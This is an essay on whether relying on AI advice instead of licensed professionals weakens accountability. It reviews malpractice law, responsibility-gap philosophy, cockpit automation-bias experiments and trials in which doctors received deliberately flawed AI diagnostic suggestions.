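# How relying on AI advice instead of human experts affects professional accountability

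## What professional accountability is and how reliance on AI could weaken it

Professional accountability is the duty of licensed people, such as doctors and lawyers, to answer to clients, courts and a licensing body for their advice, with penalties for failure. A patient harmed by careless medical advice can sue the doctor, and a medical board can suspend or revoke the doctor's licence. Chatbots now answer many questions that people used to bring to professionals, and professionals themselves use AI to read scans, draft documents and choose treatments. One argument is that this reliance will leave fewer people answerable for advice that turns out wrong and reduce public trust in the professions.

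A practising attorney makes a popular version of this argument in National Law Review's *AI Is Helpful—Until It Isn't* (2026). He or she writes that licences exist to protect the public and ensure accountability, and warns readers not to put AI's advice above a professional's. Whether the argument holds depends on what a licence secures for the client.

### What a client gets besides information

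The fullest account is *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), by Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University. Haupt starts from the imbalance of knowledge between professionals and their clients. Clients seek advice because they lack the knowledge to decide alone, which also makes it hard for them to judge the advice they get. The law makes up for this at several points.

Professionals must hold a state licence before they give advice, so clients know in advance that the adviser has passed a test of competence. While advising a client, the professional owes fiduciary duties, the special obligations of someone whom another person trusts. The duty of care requires competent and diligent work, and the duty of loyalty requires the professional to act in the client's interest. Afterwards, a court can award damages for malpractice, and the licensing body can discipline the professional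 whether or not anyone sues. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, a summary from an association of licensing regulators, adds continuing education to these mechanisms. Professionals also keep notes, so a court or board can later reconstruct who advised what, and they commonly carry insurance, so a client who wins a case can expect to collect the damages.

None of this guarantees a good result. Courts judge malpractice against the standard of care, the skill and caution the law expects of a competent professional. In medicine, Haupt describes that standard as customary care, meaning what doctors ordinarily do. A patient who followed reasonable advice and was harmed anyway has no claim. Stanford law professor David Engstrom, quoted in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), defends licensing as a guard on quality but adds that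 it restricts access and can come to prop up a profession's earnings. Any accountability lost through reliance on AI has to be measured against this existing system, which leaves many people without an adviser and many injured clients without a remedy.

Haupt thought the hard case for this arrangement was machine-learning software that gives advice directly to patients. Haupt did not see technology in general as a threat. A medical website makes information easier to find, but the reader still needs a professional to apply it to a particular case, and telemedicine is an ordinary consultation held remotely. A companion article, *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* (Haupt, 2019), observed that no comparable legal framework exists when AI gives the advice, and that professional discipline transfers especially badly. The threat of losing a licence can make a doctor more careful, but it is unlikely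 to change how a learning system behaves. Haupt's remedy was to place the duties on the human professional who uses the AI, which works only while such a professional is involved.

### One question asked three ways

Suppose a patient with heart disease takes a beta blocker, a common heart and blood-pressure medicine, feels tired all day and asks whether they can stop taking it. The right answer depends on the patient, because stopping suddenly can bring on chest pain or a heart attack in someone with heart disease. Doctors therefore usually lower the dose in steps. But this patient is simply told yes, and has a heart attack within the week.

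If a doctor gave that answer unaided, a court would apply the usual test of whether a reasonably prudent doctor in the same specialty would have said the same. If not, and if the advice caused the heart attack, the doctor would owe damages, which an insurer would normally pay. The medical board could also investigate, and the notes would show whether the doctor knew about the heart disease.

Now suppose the doctor typed the question into an AI tool, read a confident yes and passed it on. Formally, the doctor's accountability changes very little. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026), most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision, and negligent use of a flawed AI recommendation exposes the doctor and the hospital to a lawsuit much as misreading a test would. The toolmaker may be better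 protected than the doctor or the hospital. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) attribute this to the learned intermediary doctrine, a rule of US product law under which a drug or device manufacturer meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescribing clinician. When a clinician stands between the AI and the patient, the doctrine may still shield the developer from claims of failure to warn.

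The doctrine assumes that the doctor is in a good position to catch the problem. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an analysis of liability for AI misdiagnosis, disputes this for language models. When a model produces a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence, a clinician working at normal speed is less able than the developer to detect the failure. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) goes further, calling it a legal fiction that such systems are only advisory. Once senior clinicians use a system that performs better than they do, a patient will struggle to prove that missing one of its errors was negligent. Negligence could become even harder to prove if most doctors come to accept a tool's output without much checking, because a doctor who did the same would then have the defence of following ordinary practice. The patient in the example can still sue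 a named, insured and licensed person, but has a weaker case.

In the third version, the patient asks a chatbot and stops the tablets that night. No clinician stands between the developer and the patient, so, as Etkin and Joralemon point out, the basis for shielding the developer no longer applies. Nobody yet knows whether product liability, negligence or another legal theory will take its place. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US federal district court ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product for design-defect claims, but the case settled in January 2026 before any appeal court reviewed it. Free-speech law may help the developer. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2023) cites Haupt's view that the US Constitution broadly protects people who give wrong medical advice outside a professional relationship, although the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection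 agency, could treat bad AI medical advice as a deceptive business practice.

Developers also say that their products are not doctors. "Dr. A.I.", an early medical assistant for Amazon's Alexa, carried a notice to that effect, and OpenAI's spokesperson said the same of ChatGPT in 2026, when a Florida pastor sued over its medical guidance. The pastor's lawyer, quoted in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), complained that ChatGPT had acted like a medical authority with none of the responsibility. This is slightly overstated, since the patient may well have a company to sue, but the patient still lacks an adviser with a settled duty of loyalty and a licence that a board could withdraw.

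In this last version, the patient's regular doctor may end up answerable even though nobody consulted them. Etkin and Joralemon, both lawyers, argue that as chatbot advice to patients becomes foreseeable, a doctor who never asks about it may fall below the standard of care. US clinicians must already ask what a patient is taking, but that question can miss a prescribed medicine the patient has quietly stopped on a chatbot's recommendation, as happened here. They propose adding one question at intake.

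### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. People overrely on AI advice, which means that they follow it more often than its accuracy justifies.
2. Some people therefore bypass professionals, acting on AI advice without consulting the person who would have been answerable for it. Some professionals review AI output only nominally, signing it off without a check good enough to catch errors.
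3. The resulting errors have no answerable author.
4. Public trust in the professions falls.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and overreliance is hard to show. Suppose someone would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly alone and has an AI system that answers 95 correctly. If this person cannot tell which five answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept all 100, but an experimenter who looked only at those five would see the person get every one wrong. A fair test plants errors that participants are able to detect and compares the participants' answers with those of people who do the same task without advice. The premise that people rely too much on AI gains support if participants who see wrong advice do worse than people who see none, and loses support if they do about as well.

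Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. For example, a doctor might see a patient's heart disease in the notes but let the software's approval outweigh it. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it is usually right, as when the doctor never opens the notes. Researchers first studied both in aviation, and cockpit experiments remain a main source of evidence on complacency.

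Either habit can produce two kinds of mistake, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) traces to the misuse of automation that Parasuraman and Riley analysed in 1997. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the doctor follows the tool's advice and tells the patient to stop the tablets. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 article on nursing, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system flagged nothing. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical software, treats this as a separate mechanism, in which clinicians take a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance. Omission errors are probably harder to hold anyone accountable for, because the record contains no bad recommendation.

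*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes both kinds of error as an improper transfer of responsibility from clinical judgment to an algorithm. This transfer happens only in the clinician's mind, since the clinician remains legally responsible. The mismatch makes nominal review a problem for accountability as well as safety. Many writers expect chatbots to make the problem worse because chatbot prose sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible but reports finding no study that had tested it directly.

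The number of people who put health or legal questions to chatbots is weak evidence for the second premise. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications based on it. This is better evidence because it records what people did, but it doesn't establish how many would otherwise have asked a doctor. Someone who couldn't afford a consultation, or couldn't get one for months, has not lost an accountable adviser by using AI. Evidence that people bypass professionals therefore has to include what they would have done without the AI. Evidence that professionals review AI output only nominally has to include errors in work they approved that a competent check would have caught.

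The third premise is about what happens after an error, so evidence for or against it would come from courts, licensing boards and insurers. The premise holds if injured people repeatedly find that nobody has to pay, explain or face discipline. If judges and boards keep holding a professional or company answerable, the strong form of the premise fails. A weaker form could still hold, in which someone is answerable in principle but claims are too costly or too uncertain to bring.

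Trust is the least direct link. Confidence in doctors and lawyers changes for many reasons, so a fall in trust while AI was spreading would not show that AI caused it. Better evidence would come from experiments in which otherwise identical professionals do or do not use AI, or from surveys that follow the same people before and after they have relied on it. AI could also increase trust in professionals, if publicised chatbot failures remind people why they wanted a licensed adviser.

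### Accuracy and accountability

An AI adviser can give better advice than a professional and still leave nobody answerable when it errs, yet much of the public debate treats bad advice and unaccountable advice as one complaint. As an example of AI performing well, the physician Wachter writes in *ChatGPT Health* that AMIE, Google's medical AI for patients, has outperformed human clinicians across a variety of clinical cases, both in answering medical questions and in perceived empathy.

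Suppose 1,000 patients ask whether they may stop a medicine, and that doctors would answer 50 of them wrongly while an AI would answer 20 wrongly. If everyone used the AI, 30 fewer people would get a wrong answer. But the 20 who did would have an uncertain claim against a software company, whereas the 50 misadvised by doctors would have had a possible claim against an insured doctor. Most patients would probably accept that trade, and it would be odd to insist on the less accurate adviser for the sake of accountability. Losing an adviser who can be held accountable is therefore a drawback to weigh against any gains in accuracy, price or access, and does not by itself show that relying on AI is a mistake.

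Weaker liability would still be a loss, because liability compensates the injured person and the prospect of it gives an adviser a reason to take care with the next client. Other arrangements could serve some of these purposes. A no-fault scheme, of the kind *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* considers, would pay patients without requiring them to prove negligence. A developer can correct a model for every user at once, whereas a board disciplines one doctor at a time. But a patient can be paid from a fund without learning why the advice was wrong, and a developer's incentive to fix errors depends heavily on whether courts will make the developer pay for them.

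### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have asked whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for some AI errors, whatever the courts decide. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because no one controlled or could foresee what the system did. Matthias, who introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that responsibility requires control. We hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. An operator who uses an ordinary machine as its manual specifies accepts responsibility for the result, and if the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is at fault. This division breaks down for a learning machine, because neither the programmer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given case. Its behaviour comes from its training data and the environment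 in which it works, and its knowledge is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read directly.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who receives a cancer diagnosis is harmed, yet the programmer chose the safer kind of error and disclosed the system's limits. Matthias explains in a footnote that an expert can't confirm each diagnosis because the system was built for places that have no such expert, and that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. Many people likewise ask a chatbot because they cannot reach a doctor.

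Matthias's argument depends partly on machines that keep learning during use. It applies less well when a developer trains a model, tests it and releases a fixed version, because the developer could at least sample the model's failures before choosing to release it. The model's weights are still opaque to the developer, however.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there is no responsibility gap but an abundance of responsible people. Kiener separates blame from answerability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. The model case is the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He would still wrong the child's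 family if he dismissed the accident as nothing to do with him. Engineers, testers, regulators and users all contribute to what an AI system does and have duties to guard against its typical harms, so when it injures someone, many people are answerable.

Kiener concedes that having many answerable people creates a dilemma, because holding all of them answerable is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Kiener also distinguishes answerability from legal liability and allows a person to escape blame and legal redress by showing due care. The patient with the heart attack could in theory receive many sincere explanations but no compensation. The argument is a persuasive answer to Matthias on moral responsibility, but it does not restore professional accountability, which includes penalties.

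A licence can be read as a practical way out of Kiener's dilemma. It identifies in advance one person who has agreed to be held responsible, so nobody has to be picked arbitrarily afterwards. Kiener similarly allows that people may take responsibility by declaring it, which gives others permission to hold them to it. A doctor's signature under an AI's recommendation could work in this way, provided the doctor had the time and the means to check it. Otherwise the doctor is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

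## Cockpit experiments on complacency and being held to account

Airliners had computers for navigation, fuel planning and fault detection decades before doctors and lawyers had chatbots. NASA supported several of the main experiments on how people check such systems. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) begin their explanation of automation bias with this older work and conclude that the bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis.

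Some of the experiments also tested whether people check a machine more carefully when they expect to be held accountable for the result. If they do, weaker accountability would mean that more errors go undetected and fewer people are held responsible for them.

### Why people stop watching

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial control rooms. It argues that designers who think human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much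 either, because they can copy down figures without taking them in. Doctors who sign off on AI recommendations could likewise sign without thinking them through.

Bainbridge saw another, more serious problem when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. Taking over from the machine also requires skills that fade without practice. The operators of 1983 had learned these skills by running the plant by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have them.

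Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested part of this argument, which was based on earlier findings, on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine looked for engine malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the researchers counted how many of these the participants caught. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. A large difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants caught roughly four-fifths of the missed malfunctions when reliability varied and only about a third when it was constant.

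People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied, but they stopped looking for failures when they had other work to do.

A system that seldom fails would get less attention because checking it rarely reveals an error. If it errs once in 1,000 cases rather than once in 20, someone who checks every case finds an average of one error per 1,000 checks, while any neglect of the steering shows at once. People therefore shift their attention to the steering, where it makes a visible difference, and each uneventful hour seems to confirm that choice. People using a system whose reliability changes keep seeing that it can fail. However, the experiment compared steady with changing reliability, so it is only indirect evidence about rare failures.

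In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. In their account, complacency develops when other tasks compete for attention with the automated one. Automation bias arises when someone gives too little attention to evidence that contradicts a recommendation, and a person can look straight at that evidence without taking it in. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

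### Missed events and wrong instructions

An aid that recommends actions resembles a chatbot more closely than a fault detector does. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had such an aid with people who did not. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this research, gives the details.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events, about one every 40 seconds. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges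 were always right, so the students could have detected every error.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, against 3% for students without it. Any response to an event, right or wrong, counted as catching it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The figures for the wrong instructions are calculated from the other averages.

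Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a warning about modern cockpit design. Yet over all 100 events the students with the aid did better, because its help on the routine events outweighed the extra errors. The more worrying result for anyone relying on human review is that the students improved very little on the aid's own performance. A student who followed it blindly would have scored 88. The students caught between five and six of its twelve errors but failed to respond properly to about five events that it had handled correctly, so they finished less than one point ahead of it.

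On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, so they had not simply assumed it was perfect. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. Skitka's team asked them about this afterwards, though, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour.

A further experiment with 144 students tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told in training that they must verify the aid's instructions. None of these remedies reduced omission or commission errors. Explaining both kinds of error to students beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey are therefore right that training does not prevent the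 bias, although it can reduce part of it. On this evidence, requiring staff to verify AI output or get a second signature looks like a weak safeguard.

### Answering for accuracy, speed or nothing

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick next asked whether people would make fewer of these errors if they had to justify their work. Their experiment, published as *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again used simulated flight with an imperfect aid that could lead to both kinds of error. They held one group of participants accountable for overall performance, one for the accuracy of their decisions, one for how fast they responded, and one for how well they tracked the target with the joystick. A comparison group was not held accountable for any of these.

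Participants who were held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to participants' failure to consider other information and partly to their belief that the aid's judgment was better than their own.

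The attention account explains the pattern well. People have a reason to look at the gauges if they will have to justify their accuracy, but to keep looking at the target if they will have to justify their tracking. Accountability seems to direct effort towards whatever people must answer for, so it improves checking only if they must answer for accuracy.

Professionals are often accountable for several things at once. A malpractice claim resembles accountability for accuracy, although the legal test is reasonable care. A hospital that judges radiologists by how many scans they read an hour holds them accountable for speed. The 2000 experiment gives no reason to expect pressure for speed to improve checking, and it did not test what happens when demands for accuracy and speed compete.

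The results were less encouraging for professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in similar situations and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may arise because careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check. The experimenters' request may also have added little because licensed pilots already feel answerable. If so, existing professional accountability may have a useful effect that extra liability would not increase much.

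The same pilots sometimes "remembered" cues that would normally have been present but were not. This complicates any system in which professionals must explain themselves after an error. A doctor could sincerely tell a medical board that the notes had supported the AI's advice when they had not, so a record of what the doctor opened is more useful than the doctor's memory.

Wilkins's 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, and the pilot study was not one of them. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable.

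Wilkins notes that a researcher was present as an authority figure in the earlier studies, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A licensing board is much more distant than that researcher, and a lawsuit may come years after the advice. Wilkins had 40 participants play a computer simulation with no authority figure present, and told half of them to expect an interview about their play. The two halves differed in their scores and in how much they shared with an automated partner, which Wilkins calls suggestive but not conclusive.

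Accountability can also lead to worse decisions. Wilkins summarises research on accountability between people, which found that it helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. Professionals know in advance that they may have to answer for a decision, but they can often guess what the audience wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that trying to anticipate a third party's preferences sometimes makes decisions worse. If following the software becomes customary care, a doctor worried about being sued may find it safer to follow a doubtful recommendation than to depart from it.

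### From a gauge to a written answer

A student in the simulator could check the aid by glancing at a part of the screen that was never wrong. Checking a chatbot's answer about stopping a beta blocker is harder, because it means opening the patient's notes, perhaps consulting a reference work, and knowing which facts matter. This difference casts doubt on the finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report that researchers mostly link automation bias to multitasking but have also observed it in people doing a single task, possibly because the output was hard to verify. A lawyer who has plenty of time and only one AI-written memo to review might still miss its errors.

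AI advice also errs differently from the simulator's aid, which announced an event correctly, announced it wrongly or stayed silent. A written answer can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, or leave out a warning whose absence only an expert would notice. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but errors in fluent prose tend to be hard to spot.

In some ways, professionals are better placed than the students in these experiments to catch errors. A gauge in the red zone reset itself after ten seconds, so students had to check quickly while steering, whereas a lawyer may have days. Reading a memo is also more active than waiting for a rare signal, and a written answer may give reasons or sources that the reader can check. The cockpit error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a doctor or lawyer will accept bad AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues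 cite a meta-analysis from several medical specialties in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. Trials that gave doctors wrong AI suggestions provide more direct evidence on language models.

The explanation based on attention and effort probably transfers to other settings better than the numbers do. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If effort matters in this way, accountability for accuracy should help most where a professional can check a specific claim in reasonable time. Where a proper check would take as long as doing the work unaided, professionals may sign off with little checking even if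 they could be blamed for errors.

Bengio and colleagues write cautiously that the size and persistence of automation bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability", citing a 2017 review that predates the wide use of chatbots. They list greater human accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed outside AI. They also worry, much as Bainbridge did about fading skills, that people whose decision-making has deteriorated may become unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, which could weaken institutional accountability over time. They call such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and say that methods for measuring them are lacking.

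## Trials that gave doctors wrong AI suggestions

Doctors know far more about medicine than the students in the cockpit experiments knew about flying, so wrong advice might mislead them less. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians recruited had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

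In a trial that the Lahore University of Management Sciences registered as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) supplied a recommendation for each case, which the physicians could consult or ignore, and they could also use conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. According to the registration, the researchers planned errors that were subtle but clinically significant, and that trained doctors should be able to identify.

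Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave marks for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians with flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those with unaltered advice.

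An average over six cases understates the effect of a wrong answer, because both groups saw the same advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points (14.0 × 6 ÷ 3). NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. If those physicians lost nothing, the loss among the rest was about 40 points per flawed case. But physicians who spotted an error may have stopped trusting the sound advice too, in which case some of the loss came from the other three cases.

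Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It does show that doctors can still make commission errors after 20 hours of it. Half the recommendations the second group saw were wrong, far more than a doctor would expect from a tool in daily use. The cockpit research suggests that people check a system more closely when it errs often, so rarer errors might get past doctors more easily. But the patients were fictitious, and nobody could sue or discipline the doctors over them. Doctors may check more carefully when a real patient and their own licence are at stake.

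### Would the doctors have done better alone?

The trial's main limitation is that its comparison group received correct AI advice. The result shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not that they do worse than they would without AI.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial by the same team, did include doctors without AI. Its 58 physicians, who had similar training, worked through up to six cases. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those with conventional resources 42.6%, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. This gain can't be combined with the 28-point loss on a flawed case to estimate how misled doctors compare with doctors working without AI. Doctors given unaltered advice from the same model scored 84.9% in the earlier trial and 71.4% in this one, so the cases, the grading or the doctors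 must have differed.

GPT-4o working alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points on average. The doctors still did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed, and a human reviewer is supposed to catch such cases.

An earlier experiment on reading mammograms shows how much experience helps. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image and believed it came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America release,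 *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. A hospital that leaves junior doctors to check AI output is therefore relying on the people least able to resist its wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, fell from 82.3% accuracy on mammograms with right suggestions to 45.5% on those with wrong ones. Nobody read the images unaided, so that drop combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

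Two other studies did measure unaided performance, and they show that wrong AI advice can be worse than none, at least in test conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises one that tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers made more omission errors with the AI on cancers it failed to flag, detecting a median of 39% of them, compared with 71% when reading alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites the other study, a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below its baseline.

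A doctor can make the same mistake as an AI without having copied it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8% where they could not. On those figures, more than two-thirds of the shared errors would have happened anyway, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. A court or board looking at a single case would have no way to tell whether the doctor had copied the AI's error or made it independently.

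*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Accountability differs, however, because a colleague who gives a wrong second opinion also holds a licence and can be asked to explain it.

### Trials in which AI helped

Trials with planted errors show what happens when the AI is wrong, but not how often doctors who use it are wrong overall. The best evidence on overall error comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which would have revealed missed cases, were no more common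 with AI, so any overreliance among these radiologists did not cancel out the benefit.

Results for language models are more mixed. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores on difficult cases (76% against 74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians seem to have relied on it too little rather than too much, although the researchers did not measure the reason. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided on tests and treatment for five patients, and the half who had GPT-4 scored higher. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Better Together* that 3.7% of responses from physicians with GPT-4 risked mild to moderate harm, against 5.3% from those without it, and that the risk of severe harm was nearly the same in both groups. The physicians with GPT-4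 also spent almost two minutes longer on each case, which does not suggest that they reviewed its advice in name only.

A much larger trial, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two Chinese hospitals, looked for copying in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients in the waiting room and writes the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it.

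The researchers tested whether specialists were adopting the chatbot's conclusions by training a classifier on 876 sets of clinical notes to tell which patients had used PreA. The classifier did no better than chance, and notes from the two groups showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted what the AI wrote.

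That conclusion is too strong given the study's design. The researchers showed specialists the report only on the patient's phone, to stop anyone copying it into the notes. A specialist who accepted PreA's diagnosis and typed it in the usual few words would have left notes much like any others. Most of the specialists (72 of 111) called PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so it probably influenced some of them. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report.

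Tao and colleagues also planted no errors, so the trial cannot show how many a specialist would have caught. The specialists' notes were often incomplete. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, more than a quarter, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis. If one of those patients later complained, a board would find a detailed account from the chatbot and very little from the licensed specialist. The phone may be the most useful part of PreA's design, because making doctors write their own notes is a simple way to make copying harder, even if it can't stop them from agreeing too readily.

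### Warning lights and explanations

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of the cases for everyone. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw two cues, one giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and the other rating each recommendation with a number and a traffic light.

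LUMS set out the rating method when it registered the trial. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produce a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determines the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is normally right 85% of the time, ratings of 95%, 80% and 50% average 75% and give a red light, while ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% average 99% and give an orange light.

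Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. The benefit was clearer than that of the permanent "Verify" label in the cockpit research, probably because a red light marks the answers that most need checking. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial cannot show which of them helped.

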